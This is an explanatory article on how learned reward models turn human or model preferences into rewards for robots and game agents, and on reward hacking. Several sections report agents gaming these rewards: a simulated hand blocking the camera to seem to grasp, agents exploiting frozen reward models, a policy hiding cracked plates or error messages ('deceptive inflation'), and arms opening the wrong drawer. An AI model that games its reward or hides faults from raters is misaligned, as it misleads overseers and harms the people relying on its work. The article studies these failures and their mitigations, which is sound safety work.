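Many reward models turn judgements into numbers with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The *Bradley–Terry model* gives each option a score, its *utility* $U$. The probability that a person prefers A to B then depends only on the difference between their utilities:

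$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(U_A - U_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

If the utilities are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 0.8 raises it to 69%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in much the same way. Adding 10 to every utility changes none of the probabilities, so a utility is meaningful only relative to other utilities.

The gap between two utilities measures how reliably people choose one option over the other, not how much they care. If nine raters in ten prefer a delivery without a spill, the best-fitting gap is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, whether the robot spilled tea on a saucer or boiling water on someone's lap.

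### Comparing short clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the model to train simulated robots and players of Atari games. Contractors read a description of the task, one or two sentences long, and then watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds. For each pair they chose the better clip, called it a tie or said that they couldn't compare the two. The network predicted a reward $\hat r$ for every step, and a clip's utility was the sum over its steps:

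$$U_A = \sum_{t \in A} \hat r(o_t, a_t)$$

Training adjusted $\hat r$ to make the contractors' choices as probable as possible. A tie counted as half a preference for each clip, and the software discarded pairs that a contractor couldn't compare. The contractors didn't mark which steps made a clip better, so the network had to learn this from many comparisons. Meanwhile, the agent trained on the predicted rewards and supplied new clips.

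The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of any choice therefore never falls below 5%, and a choice that contradicts the model adds at most $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$ to the loss. Without this assumption, a single careless click could add far more, and the network would distort its other scores to fit that click.

Agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward in most of the eight simulated robot tasks. Each comparison took three to five seconds. On one task, with a four-legged robot, human comparisons worked better than comparisons computed from the true reward. The contractors had been told to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which turned out to be useful guidance. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed,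 using 900 comparisons they made themselves in less than an hour.

Christiano and colleagues found that people were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. They also found that comparisons had to continue throughout training. When they collected comparisons only at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to keep a rally going forever instead of scoring.

### Why two visits to a house are hard to compare

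*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* likens picking the better of two episodes in DeepMind's Playhouse to comparing apples and oranges, because the episodes may have nothing in common. In one, a setter asks for a row of yellow fruit. In the other, she asks how many chairs there are and then wants a duck moved to the bathroom. Two clips of a hopping robot are easier to compare because they show the same body attempting the same thing.

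DeepMind could have started two episodes with the same room and instruction, but they would soon have diverged. If one agent asks which ball the setter means and the other picks one up, the setter's next sentence will differ, and so will the rest of the episode.

The researchers solved this by comparing moments within one episode. If a rater puts a positive mark between two moments, they assume she prefers the later one, and if the mark is negative, they assume she prefers the earlier one. Both moments have the same room, the same setter and usually the same instruction, and the rater never has to choose between two recordings. Economists call a choice between outcomes at different times "inter-temporal", so DeepMind named the method the Inter-temporal Bradley–Terry model.

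Raters made the 5.1 million marks by scrolling back and forth through each recording and clicking on moments of progress or regress. Some recordings showed two people, which gave the reward model long stretches of good behaviour. Others showed people instructing the cloned agent, or taking over its body when it failed, which gave the reward model examples of mistakes and corrections.

### From marks to a reward

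At each moment the reward model outputs a utility $U(x_{\le t})$, where $x_{\le t}$ is everything the solver has seen and read so far. Training takes two moments from one episode, with utilities $u_1$ for the earlier and $u_2$ for the later, and applies a loss that depends on the marks between them:

| Marks between the two moments | Loss | Loss if $u_1 = 0.2$ and $u_2 = 1.0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Only positive | $-\ln \sigma(u_2 - u_1)$ | 0.37 |
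| Only negative | $-\ln \sigma(u_1 - u_2)$ | 1.17 |
| None | $C\,(u_2-u_1)^2$ | $0.64\,C$ |
| Both kinds | The pair is left out | None |

Suppose the utility is 0.2 just before the solver picks up the cup and 1.0 just after, and a rater has put a positive mark between the two moments. The model gives her judgement a probability of 69%, so the loss is $-\ln 0.69 \approx 0.37$. If the utilities differed by 2, the loss would fall to 0.13. If the mark had been negative, the original utilities would give a loss of 1.17, and training would lower the later one.

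The constant $C$ sets how strongly training holds the utility steady where raters made no marks. This part of the loss appears only in the paper's appendix, but it largely determines how the agent learns to treat things that raters overlook.

DeepMind also created artificial examples of bad behaviour. For about a third of the episodes, the software replaced either the setter's instruction with one from another episode or something the solver had said. For example, an episode in which the solver was asked for a duck and fetched it could be changed so that the instruction asked for a chair. These examples teach the reward model to check behaviour against the instruction, but not to judge how the solver carries it out, because the solver's movements are the same in both versions.

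The reward for each step is the change in utility:

$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t)$$

In the example, picking up the cup raises the utility from 0.2 to 1.0, so the agent earns a reward of 0.8. If it drops the cup and the utility returns to 0.2, it earns −0.8. It earns nothing for standing still with the cup. If the reward were the utility itself, an agent holding the cup could collect 1.0 at every step and would have little reason to hand it over.

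The agent then practised against recorded setters. DeepMind also tried replacing the recordings with a second agent that had learned to give instructions by copying people. Agents trained this way did as well with live setters as those trained on recordings, but worse on a set of deliberately difficult requests.

The researchers also built an alternative reward model that predicted the marks directly, giving the probability of a positive mark, a negative mark or no mark at each step. Agents trained on it performed better than the clone but clearly worse than those trained on differences in utility.

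### What the trained agent could do

People gave the finished agent live instructions, about 3.5 per five-minute episode, and reported after each instruction whether the agent had succeeded. It succeeded 89% of the time. Abramson and colleagues give this as 93% of the human rate in some parts of the paper and 92% in others, which implies that people in the same role succeeded about 96% or 97% of the time.

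The agent improved most at moving things. On a scripted test of putting one object next to another, the clone stopped improving after about 700,000 training updates. Adding the learned reward roughly doubled the success rate. The agent also finished tasks sooner than the clone, and on the researchers' difficult requests it outperformed a clone with more than twice as many parameters.

Its answers to questions improved less. The training settings may be one reason. For movement, the cloning loss had a weight of 1 and the reinforcement loss a weight of 0.5. For language, the weights were 5 and 0.1. The losses have different scales, so these numbers aren't directly comparable, but the ratio of cloning weight to reinforcement weight was 25 times higher for language than for movement. The researchers also added a penalty for departing from the clone's pattern of when to speak. They don't say whether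 these settings explain the difference.

The way the reward model scores answers may pose another difficulty. In one example the researchers show, it gave wrong answers negative rewards, but a plausible wrong answer received a smaller penalty than an incoherent one. This ranking is sensible if the aim is to measure how close the agent came, but it also means that an agent that has to say something loses less by guessing plausibly than by talking nonsense.

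DeepMind then tested whether repeating the process would help, using requests to build towers. The team collected 55,000 episodes with the clone, had people mark them, and trained a reward model and a new agent. It then collected another 66,000 episodes with that agent and repeated the same steps. Each round produced a better agent, and the second scored higher than people on a test of tower building. This is good evidence that copying people needn't limit an agent to their level. But the test covers a single task, and human judges scored it from recordings, so an agent that had learned to build towers that only look right on a recording would also do well.

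In another encouraging result, the agent's predicted reward rose during training, and it rose just as much on episodes held back from training. The agent had therefore learned more than how to handle particular rooms and instructions. However, the reward model scored both sets of episodes, so any mistake it made in both would have raised the predicted reward in both.

### Things that nobody marked

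A rater may leave part of a recording unmarked because she approved of it, thought it unimportant or didn't see what happened. DeepMind's loss treats all three cases the same, so the reward model learns to treat an unmarked spill as neutral rather than uncertain.

This rule also helps stop the utility from drifting upwards during uneventful stretches, which could let the agent earn reward by wandering about. Most of an episode is uneventful, with only 14 marks in five minutes, so a model that left all the time between marks unconstrained would probably be worse.

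Discounting can encourage such spills even if raters don't care about speed. With DeepMind's discount factor of 0.96, a reward that arrives ten steps sooner is worth about 50% more, since $1/0.96^{10} \approx 1.5$. If raters mark only the arrival, training will therefore favor spilling some of the tea when that lets the agent arrive ten steps sooner.

Training also leaves out pairs that span both positive and negative marks. Suppose the solver picks up the cup, breaks a vase on the way and puts the cup beside the setter. A rater gives two positive marks and one negative. Training uses the pairs that span only one of these events, but not the pair that spans all three. The training data therefore include no judgment from the rater on whether delivering the cup justified breaking the vase. If the reward model learns a change of about the same size for each mark, it will score the whole sequence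 as a modest success.

The changes in reward needn't be equal in size, because the Bradley–Terry model gives larger differences to events on which raters agree more. But agreement doesn't measure how serious an event is. If raters almost always agree that picking up the right cup is progress but disagree about whether a chipped vase is worth marking, the reward model will give the chip a smaller change in reward. An engineer who knew that breakages were expensive could give those marks extra weight, but DeepMind's interface recorded only whether a mark was positive or negative.

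### Habits that survive the reward

The agent kept training on human recordings while it learned from the reward. This keeps it close to the behaviour that raters have judged, where the reward model is reliable. It also stops the agent from forgetting skills that the reward does not reinforce.

The drawback of imitation is that it preserves habits the raters never mark. If 60% of demonstrators carry cups with a thumb over the rim and raters ignore the grip, the agent will tend to keep that grip.

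Even a habit that raters dislike may persist. A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose the agent makes one choice of grip, uses its thumb with probability $p$, and loses 0.8 in reward whenever it does. With DeepMind's weights for movement, the combined loss is

$$-0.6\ln p - 0.4\ln(1-p) + 0.5 \times 0.8\,p$$

This is smallest at $p = 0.5$, so the raters' disapproval has reduced the habit from 60% of deliveries to 50%. Reducing it to 10% would take a penalty of about 11, nearly 14 times as large. A real agent makes many linked choices, and DeepMind averaged its losses over different sets of episodes, so the true balance would be different. But the calculation shows that a clear negative mark may not remove a habit while the agent is still learning to imitate the people who have it.

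Reducing the weight on cloning would let the reward change more of the agent's habits, good and bad. It would also move the agent further from the behaviour the raters had judged, so they would have to mark new episodes sooner. The work on towers collected new marks in rounds, and each round needed more than 50,000 new episodes.

### Progress that doesn't last

DeepMind's reward is the change in utility, so gains and losses cancel when the agent counts them equally. If it gains 0.8 by picking up a cup and loses 0.8 by dropping it, the total is zero. The pacing robot that earned praise for every step forward would get no net reward, provided that each return restored the utility to its earlier value.

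With a discount factor of 0.96 the cancellation is incomplete, because the loss comes later and counts for less. If the agent drops the cup ten steps after picking it up, the sequence is worth

$$0.8 - 0.96^{10} \times 0.8 \approx 0.27$$

This figure is calculated from the published settings. DeepMind reported no agent that picked things up in order to drop them, and there is little reason to expect one, because picking the cup up and keeping it is worth the full 0.8, while picking it up and dropping it every ten steps forever is worth only 0.48. Potential-based shaping avoids the problem by multiplying the later utility by the discount factor, which DeepMind's formula doesn't do.

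The more likely effect is that the agent rushes. A careless grip that fails after ten steps is worth 0.27 now, slightly more than a secure grip that the agent achieves 27 steps later. If the agent has to choose between them and can't try again after a drop, it should choose the careless grip.

Discounting also worsens the short-sightedness that Abramson and colleagues warn about, in which an agent avoids a necessary step because raters usually mark it as a setback.

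Suppose a chair blocks the way to the setter, and the agent has to put the cup down to move it. A rater marks putting the cup down as a setback, worth −0.8. Twenty steps later the agent picks the cup up again for 0.8, and ten steps after that it delivers it for another 0.8. The plan gains 0.8 overall, but its discounted value is

$$-0.8 + 0.96^{20} \times 0.8 + 0.96^{30} \times 0.8 \approx -0.21$$

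An agent that maximised this reward would do better to stand behind the chair holding the cup, which earns zero reward. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 would make the plan worthwhile, with a value of about 0.45, but it would also make learning harder because the agent would have to trace each reward back over many more steps. The researchers suggest asking people to judge longer stretches of an interaction, but note that the agent would then get feedback less often.

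### Asking a vision-language model instead

Few projects can collect five million marks. In 2025 and 2026 many researchers turned to *vision-language models*, large networks pretrained on images and text that can answer questions about a video. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods of judging robot behaviour that build on pretrained models of this general kind. Some output a probability of success, and others a percentage of the task completed, a preference between two attempts or an estimate of the time left. All are called reward models, although they might give very different scores to a robot that has just dropped a cup.

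One approach keeps the 2017 procedure but uses a vision-language model instead of contractors to judge which of two recordings is better. In *SPEAR*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that each query is expensive and that the models often give no preference when the difference is hard to see. Their method queries the model only about pairs that are informative and easy to tell apart. It averaged an 88.9% success rate on a set of handling tasks, 23.3 percentage points higher than the methods they compared it with. Querying only about visible differences saves money but is likely to miss small faults in handling.

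A model's answers can also be wrong because they describe things that aren't in the picture. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a method that trains the policy directly on the model's preferences, without a reward model. The method randomly switches off parts of the policy network during training, which makes the network less likely to memorise false labels. This helps with scattered errors, but if the model's labels consistently favour fast deliveries with spills, the policy will still learn that preference.

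A cheaper approach labels frames by elapsed time, so nobody has to watch the recordings. In a recording of a successful task, the frame at time $t$ out of $T$ gets a progress score of $t/T$, so the halfway frame scores 0.5. The score is wrong when the demonstrator pauses or fumbles, because it keeps rising, and the method gives no sensible label for a failed attempt.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines progress scores with comparisons. Its training data include more than a million recordings, many of them of failed attempts, from 21 types of robot. The software pairs a success with a failure at the same task and trains the model to rank the success higher. It also pairs behaviour that fits an instruction with behaviour that doesn't, much as DeepMind did, and plays successful recordings backwards to simulate lost progress.

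The researchers tested the model by having it rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. They measured the ranking with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Training on progress scores alone gave a $\tau$ of 0.31. Adding comparisons raised it to 0.54, and adding failed attempts as well raised it to 0.64. Without ties, these figures would mean that the model ordered about 66%, 77% and 82% of pairs correctly. The Bradley–Terry idea of learning from choices is therefore still useful, even when software makes the choices.

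On a real robot arm, training with this reward for up to 45 minutes raised success on one task from 20% to 85%. Training with a rival reward model, RoboReward, led to 55% success. RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object. Each success rate comes from 20 attempts. People still had to reset the scene.

### How well these models agree with people

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that 22 vision-language models gave 2,831 robot episodes with human-checked scores, on a scale from 1 for no progress to 5 for success. No model did well on all tasks. The researchers' own two models came first and fourth, though their training data had been prepared in the same way as the test data. On a real robot, rewards from the larger of these two trained a better policy than rewards from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but rewards from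 people worked best.

Lee and colleagues also trained policies in simulation with reward models of varying accuracy, and found a correlation of 0.83 between a model's accuracy and the resulting policy's success. A small average error on a benchmark is therefore useful, but it doesn't show which mistakes remain, and a policy may learn from those mistakes.

Reward models match human ratings least often where people care about how the robot does the job. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, took real robot attempts that people had scored from 0 to 100 and checked how often three reward models ranked pairs of attempts in the same order as the human scores. Guessing would match the human order 50% of the time.

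| Task | Pairs ordered as people ordered them |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing | 72–77% |
| Turning objects, pouring | Low to mid 60s |
| Using tools | 52–62% |

In one recording, a robot pouring nuts from a cup spills some outside the plate, and two of the models kept raising their scores during the spill. In another, which the researchers filmed themselves, a robot lifts a lid and knocks it into a bowl, which the instruction forbids. All three models still gave high rewards. The researchers blame the small number of failures in the training data. When they added videos of real failures to one model's prompt, its rankings moved closer to people's.

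Newer models have since overtaken the ones used in these tests. In November 2026, Liang, Lin and colleagues published a test of 27 evaluators, including current general-purpose models. They collected 1,117 videos of real robots and had annotators record, frame by frame, when each part of a task was achieved or lost. The best evaluators were good at judging whole attempts. When OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored several attempts at the same task, the one with the highest final score was the most complete at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice.

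They were much worse at noticing when a robot lost ground. The researchers compared the evaluators' scores with the annotators' record at one-second intervals:

| Evaluator | Real setbacks it detected | Reported setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole video in order | 24% | 74% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown two moments at a time | 36% | 33% |
| Robometer | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward | 4% | 21% |

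When GPT-6.1 Sol was shown two moments at a time, much like the comparison DeepMind drew from its raters' marks, it detected more setbacks but raised many more false alarms. General-purpose models detected drops fairly well relative to how often they reported setbacks overall, but they barely exceeded that rate when the robot put an object in the wrong place. Unlike a drop, a neat placement on the wrong shelf looks like progress to anyone who hasn't checked the instruction.

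A common test of reward models hides this weakness because it measures how closely a model's scores rise with time in successful recordings. Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that a clock would get a perfect score without seeing the video. RoboReward scored 0.81 out of 1 on this test but detected only 4% of setbacks.

DeepMind's expensive marks had an advantage here because its raters recorded setbacks directly, and the loss lowered the utility when they did. A model trained on successful demonstrations and elapsed time gets no examples of setbacks. Playing recordings backwards can create artificial examples, but a cup being dropped doesn't look like a reversed recording of someone picking it up.

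How much this matters depends on how the model is used. An engineer choosing the best of ten recordings for further training needs only a good ranking of whole attempts, which the best current models can provide. An agent that trains on the score at every step will repeat any mistake the model doesn't penalize, so it needs a model that lowers the score when the spill happens.

It also needs a model that can indicate when the camera view doesn't show enough to judge. None of the 27 evaluators could do this, and most of the evaluators that compared two moments still reported progress when the camera showed nothing relevant. Extra cameras helped the models built to use them. One version of the Robo-Dopamine model detected 52% of setbacks from a single view and 57% from several, and the share of its alarms that were correct rose from 16% to 22%.

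## When an agent earns approval without doing the task

Training on approval strengthens whatever behaviour earns approval. If a rater approves of every recording in which a cup seems to arrive safely, a robot can earn her approval by delivering cups safely or by making bad deliveries look safe. *Reward hacking* means gaining high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Pacing back and forth to collect praise is one form. In the cases below, wrong behaviour looks right to a rater or scores well with a reward model.

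### Where the mistaken approval comes from

Mistaken approval has three main causes, and a cup of tea can illustrate each:

- *The rater can't see what matters.* The cup has a crack on the side facing away from the camera.
- *The rater sees it and misjudges it.* The cup stands partly over the edge of the table, in plain view, and she thinks it will stay there.
- *The reward model errs where it has no data.* The robot pins the cup against the wall with its elbow. No rater has ever judged anything like this, and the model's guess happens to be high.

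An engineer can often find the cause by showing the rater the recording. If she rejects it, the reward model is at fault. If she approves it, the engineer can show her the cup from the other side. If she then changes her mind, the recording didn't show something she needed to see. If she still approves and the cup later falls, she misjudged it.

New ratings can correct a reward model's wrong predictions about the elbow, but they won't help with the crack, because people rating footage from the same camera will make the same mistake each time.

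### A hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the method Christiano and colleagues developed, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. The robot was trained on people's choices between short clips, and it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

In a flat picture, a hand in front of an object can look like it is grasping the object. Hovering is also easier than grasping, so the robot probably found it sooner. OpenAI says that such policies "trick the evaluators", but the robot could learn to do this without intending to, because its hand sometimes blocked the view by chance and raters preferred those clips.

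The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth. OpenAI doesn't report how often the robot hovered before or after the change, so the case is good evidence that this can happen but doesn't show how common it is.

### Atari agents and a frozen reward model

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine video games without showing them the score. Each agent first learned to imitate an expert's recorded play. It then trained on a reward model fitted to comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds. As the agent improved, the researchers collected comparisons of its latest play and updated the reward model, using up to 6,800 comparisons per game.

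They then froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. The predicted reward climbed steeply while the true score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored highly.

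Fooled raters are an unlikely explanation, because in most of the experiments a program made the comparisons from the true score and couldn't misjudge them. The reward model had learned from the play of an earlier agent that went on to succeed, and the new agent reached situations that the earlier one never had.

Human contractors misjudged some of the clips they compared. They were told to judge only the outcome visible in a clip, but they also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The resulting reward trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. Agents trained on human comparisons did clearly worse than those trained on the program's comparisons in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and better only in Beamrider. Part of the gap in Montezuma's Revenge came from a difference in aim, since the contractors penalised dying and the game's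 score doesn't.

### What the rater believes about the part she can't see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when raters see only part of what an agent does. A rater fills the gaps with her beliefs. If she sees a recording $o$, the value she expects is

$$G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\,G(s)$$

where $s$ is a possible course of events, $G(s)$ is its true value, and $B(s \mid o)$ is the probability she gives it after seeing the recording. A reward model fitted to her choices learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, and training then favours whatever looks best to her.

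Suppose a robot puts away the plates, and a rater judges its work from a photograph of the kitchen. If all the plates are intact, the robot can stack them, which is worth 5 to the household, or spread them over the counter to show that they are intact, which is worth only 2 because somebody has to put them away. If a plate cracks, the robot can leave that plate on the counter, which is worth 3, or hide it in the stack, which is worth −2 because someone may cut a hand.

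A stack with a hidden crack looks the same in the photograph as an intact one. If the rater assigns probability $p$ to a hidden crack whenever she sees a full stack, the stack's expected value to her is $5(1-p) - 2p = 5 - 7p$.

| Rater's suspicion, $p$ | What a full stack looks worth | Best-looking choice after a crack | Best-looking choice when all are intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.3 | Hide the plate | Stack them |
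| 35% | 2.55 | Leave the plate out | Stack them |
| 50% | 1.5 | Leave the plate out | Spread them over the counter |

With a trusting rater, the robot hides the fault. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*: the policy earns more approval by increasing the rater's overestimate of its results. With a very suspicious rater, the robot clutters the counter to prove that it did well. They call this *overjustification*: the policy reduces the rater's underestimate of its results, but the actual results are worse. Only a rater whose suspicion lies between about 29% and 43% rewards the right behaviour in both cases. Telling raters to look out for tricks may therefore stop the robot from hiding the fault but lead it to clutter the counter instead.

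Lang and colleagues proved that at least one of the two failures must occur whenever the policy that looks best isn't truly best and the truly best policy doesn't look best. The proof is short. Let $J$ be a policy's true average value, $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average value in the rater's eyes, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ her average overestimate and underestimate. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

The policy that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, so its $E^+ - E^-$ must be larger. Either its $E^+$ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its $E^-$ is lower, which is overjustification.

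The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, a camera that always shows the same events in the same way, and a rater who chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model. Lang and colleagues regard the last assumption as optimistic, because real people are less consistent. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the loss will be.

They tested the theory with a simulated rater and a software agent that could hide error messages while installing programs. The agent switched between hiding and honest behaviour almost exactly where the theory predicted. When they built the rater's beliefs into the learning method, it found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. This correction can't supply missing information. If the two stacks of plates always look alike, no number of comparisons will reveal their separate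 values.

Lang and colleagues cite detailed evidence of trained systems misleading human raters, but that evidence comes from language models. For embodied agents, the 2017 hand is a clear case but only an anecdote. Recent measurements on robots mostly concern errors in reward models.

### When the score rises and success doesn't

*Over-optimisation* occurs when training keeps raising the learned reward while true success falls, as with the frozen Atari models. At first, many of the ways to score higher involve doing the task better. Once the agent has used those up, the remaining gains may come mostly from the reward model's mistakes.

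The mistakes can also dominate from the start of training. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to judge whether a simulated arm had completed an assembly task. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose but the arm never completed the task. The model often marked the task complete too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the part, so the reward gave the arm no incentive to continue.

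The researchers reduced these false alarms by having a second model rewrite the instruction and checking each version on three to ten demonstrations. They scored a version by the share of unfinished moments it correctly rejected, plus 0.01 times the share of finished moments it correctly accepted. An instruction that rejected everything would score 1.00 out of 1.01 yet teach the robot nothing, so they repeated the search from several starting points and kept the best result. Policies trained with the new instructions did better than those trained with rival reward models of this kind.

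*RARM* (2026) describes a similar weakness in models that estimate progress, which can give high scores to states that look plausible but are physically wrong. *WoVR* (2026) explains that when a policy practises in a learned simulator, prediction errors can build up over a long simulated run until the simulator shows a success that wouldn't happen in reality. Training then pushes the policy towards that false success.

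### Better at the task and worse at the same time

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a form of reward hacking that a rising success rate can hide. They trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer in a set, using reward models that judged its camera images. The simulator separately recorded which drawer had moved. Before training, the arm succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer instead in 14.1%.

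| Source of the reward | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's record of the task | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The fault carried over to a real robot arm. After training on Robometer's scores, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials, while success rose from 10.8% to 17.5%. After training on the simulator's record instead, wrong-drawer failures were 10.0% and success was 20.0%. Each figure comes from 120 trials. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, training on Robometer's scores raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong block from 20% to 69%.

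The usual checks would not have revealed a problem. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher about 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, that figure fell to 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The overall figure stayed high because most failures made no progress and were easy to recognise.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The best policy then gives each possible attempt $\tau$ the probability

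$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the score of the attempt. When the penalty is strong, a type of attempt becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. It doesn't have to outscore success. Before training, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, which puts the remaining failures at about 0.18. If every attempt scored exactly the average for its type, the formula would give:

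| Penalty strength, $\beta$ | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% |
| 1 | 23% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 23% |

This simplified calculation comes close to the simulator result, where the arm ended up succeeding in about 27% of attempts and choosing the wrong drawer in 25%. Both outcomes became more common as fewer attempts achieved nothing.

With weaker penalties, the highest scores matter more than the averages. In a restricted version of the experiment, where the policy chose among 24 fixed options, one training method settled on the highest-scoring ones. In both runs, the policy came to open mostly wrong drawers and succeeded less often, which is over-optimisation in the usual sense.

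Better reward models reduce the problem but don't remove it. On a real two-stage task, Liang and colleagues raised success from 20% to 70% by training with Robometer. Training with RoboReward, which often rewarded picking up the wrong object, left success at 20%. Luo and colleagues later found the same kind of mistake in Robometer. Both models learned mainly from software-generated labels, so these findings are weak evidence about crowdsourced labels. A person who had read "open the middle drawer" would probably notice if the upper one opened instead.

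### Fresh ratings and more views

When people rate the newest policy, the reward model is trained on the behaviour that policy has just learned. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. When they kept collecting comparisons, the score sometimes dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when labels were noisy. The endless Pong rallies in Christiano and colleagues' experiments also resulted from collecting comparisons only at the start.

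Some evidence also comes from real robots. In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a policy inside a learned video simulator that also predicted success. They ran the improved policy on a real arm, added its successes and near misses to the simulator's training data, and trained the policy again. The second round raised the real-world success rate by a further 13.3 percentage points on average over two tasks. Some of that gain may have come from the extra training rather than the new data. The simulator's errors were large enough to matter, since its predictions of success or failure at pushing a cube matched the real outcome only 78% of the time.

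Some researchers try to do without fresh ratings. In *Dream2Reward*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on successful demonstrations to predict how the scene should change next. The model scores a robot by how closely the actual change matches the prediction. They report less reward hacking than with models that estimate progress, even though their own model stays frozen.

An extra view could reveal a fault that the first camera misses, but there is little direct evidence that it works as a safeguard. The white lines added in 2017 gave raters a depth cue but no second view. In Robo-Dopamine, extra cameras slightly improved the detection of setbacks, but this doesn't show what a policy would learn from the improved scores. A policy trained with two cameras may also find a wrong position that looks right from both.

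### Penalties, ensembles and checks before training

A penalty for moving away from the starting policy keeps the agent near behaviour that raters have judged. DeepMind needed one only for its Playhouse agent's choice of when to speak, although continued cloning also limited how far the agent moved. In the simplified drawer calculation, doubling the penalty weight $\beta$ from 0.5 to 1 cuts wrong drawers from 23% to 18%, but it also cuts success from 30% to 23%, because the penalty applies to good and bad changes alike. Consistent with this, Luo and colleagues found that wrong-drawer failures grew with distance from the starting policy at every checkpoint, so gentler training only slowed their growth.

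An *ensemble* is a group of reward models trained separately on the same judgements. The models tend to disagree most about behaviour unlike anything in their data, so an engineer can use the lowest of their scores as the reward, or reduce the reward when their scores differ. Coste and colleagues (2024) found that this reduces over-optimisation, though they studied language models rather than embodied agents. Ibarz and colleagues considered ensembles only as a way to choose which clips to label, and found them no better than random choice.

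Ensembles of reward models offer little protection when all the models make the same mistake. RoboReward gave failed attempts that opened the wrong drawer an average score of 0.95, compared with 0.79 for all attempts, and Robometer made the same error on its own scale. Combining the two would probably still train the arm to open the wrong drawer.

Luo and colleagues propose a check that engineers can run before training. The engineers record attempts by the starting policy, have someone label the successes and wrong-object failures, and compare the reward model's average scores. If the wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more common. The check was correct in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies, seven of which they had predicted in advance. It takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It covers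 only failures that someone has defined and that the starting policy already produces.

When the check finds a problem, the reward has to change. In the simulator, Luo and colleagues moved every object that the instruction didn't name back to its original place, re-rendered the images and scored them with Robometer. An attempt that opened the wrong drawer then looked as if nothing had happened. Training on these scores raised the success rate by 14.1 points and the rate of opening the wrong drawer by only 1.9. On the real robot arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. The method needs a simulator for training, and it would hide a vase that the robot had knocked over, because the software would stand it up again before scoring.

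### Letting raters guide only the search

All these safeguards leave approval, or a model's prediction of it, as the measure of success. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, gave raters a smaller role. In their method, Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), the goal is a particular state of the world, such as a set of positions for the objects in a kitchen. The robot learns to reach it like this:

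1. People see two situations that the robot has reached and choose the one closer to the goal. A network learns from their answers to estimate the distance $f$ from any situation to the goal.
2. The software picks a situation that the robot has reached before, favouring those with a small estimated distance. The robot returns there and then moves at random.
3. The software treats each run as a demonstration of how to reach wherever it ended. If the robot was aiming for the shelf and left the cup on the floor, the run becomes an example of putting a cup on the floor.
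4. The policy learns from these examples by cloning, with the situation reached as its instruction.

People's answers affect where the robot explores, but the policy gets no reward for pleasing people. If everybody prefers a hand hovering in front of an object, the robot will spend time hovering and learn to hover on request, but hovering still won't count as reaching a goal in which the object is in the hand.

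Torne and colleagues tested HuGE on a simulated kitchen task with 109 people in 13 countries, who gave 2,678 labels. The researchers suggested that each person give 30 labels, which took less than two minutes. The robot learned better from these labels than from labels generated by a program. It also did better than with 1,670 labels from four people. The variety of raters therefore did no obvious harm, though the larger group also gave more labels.

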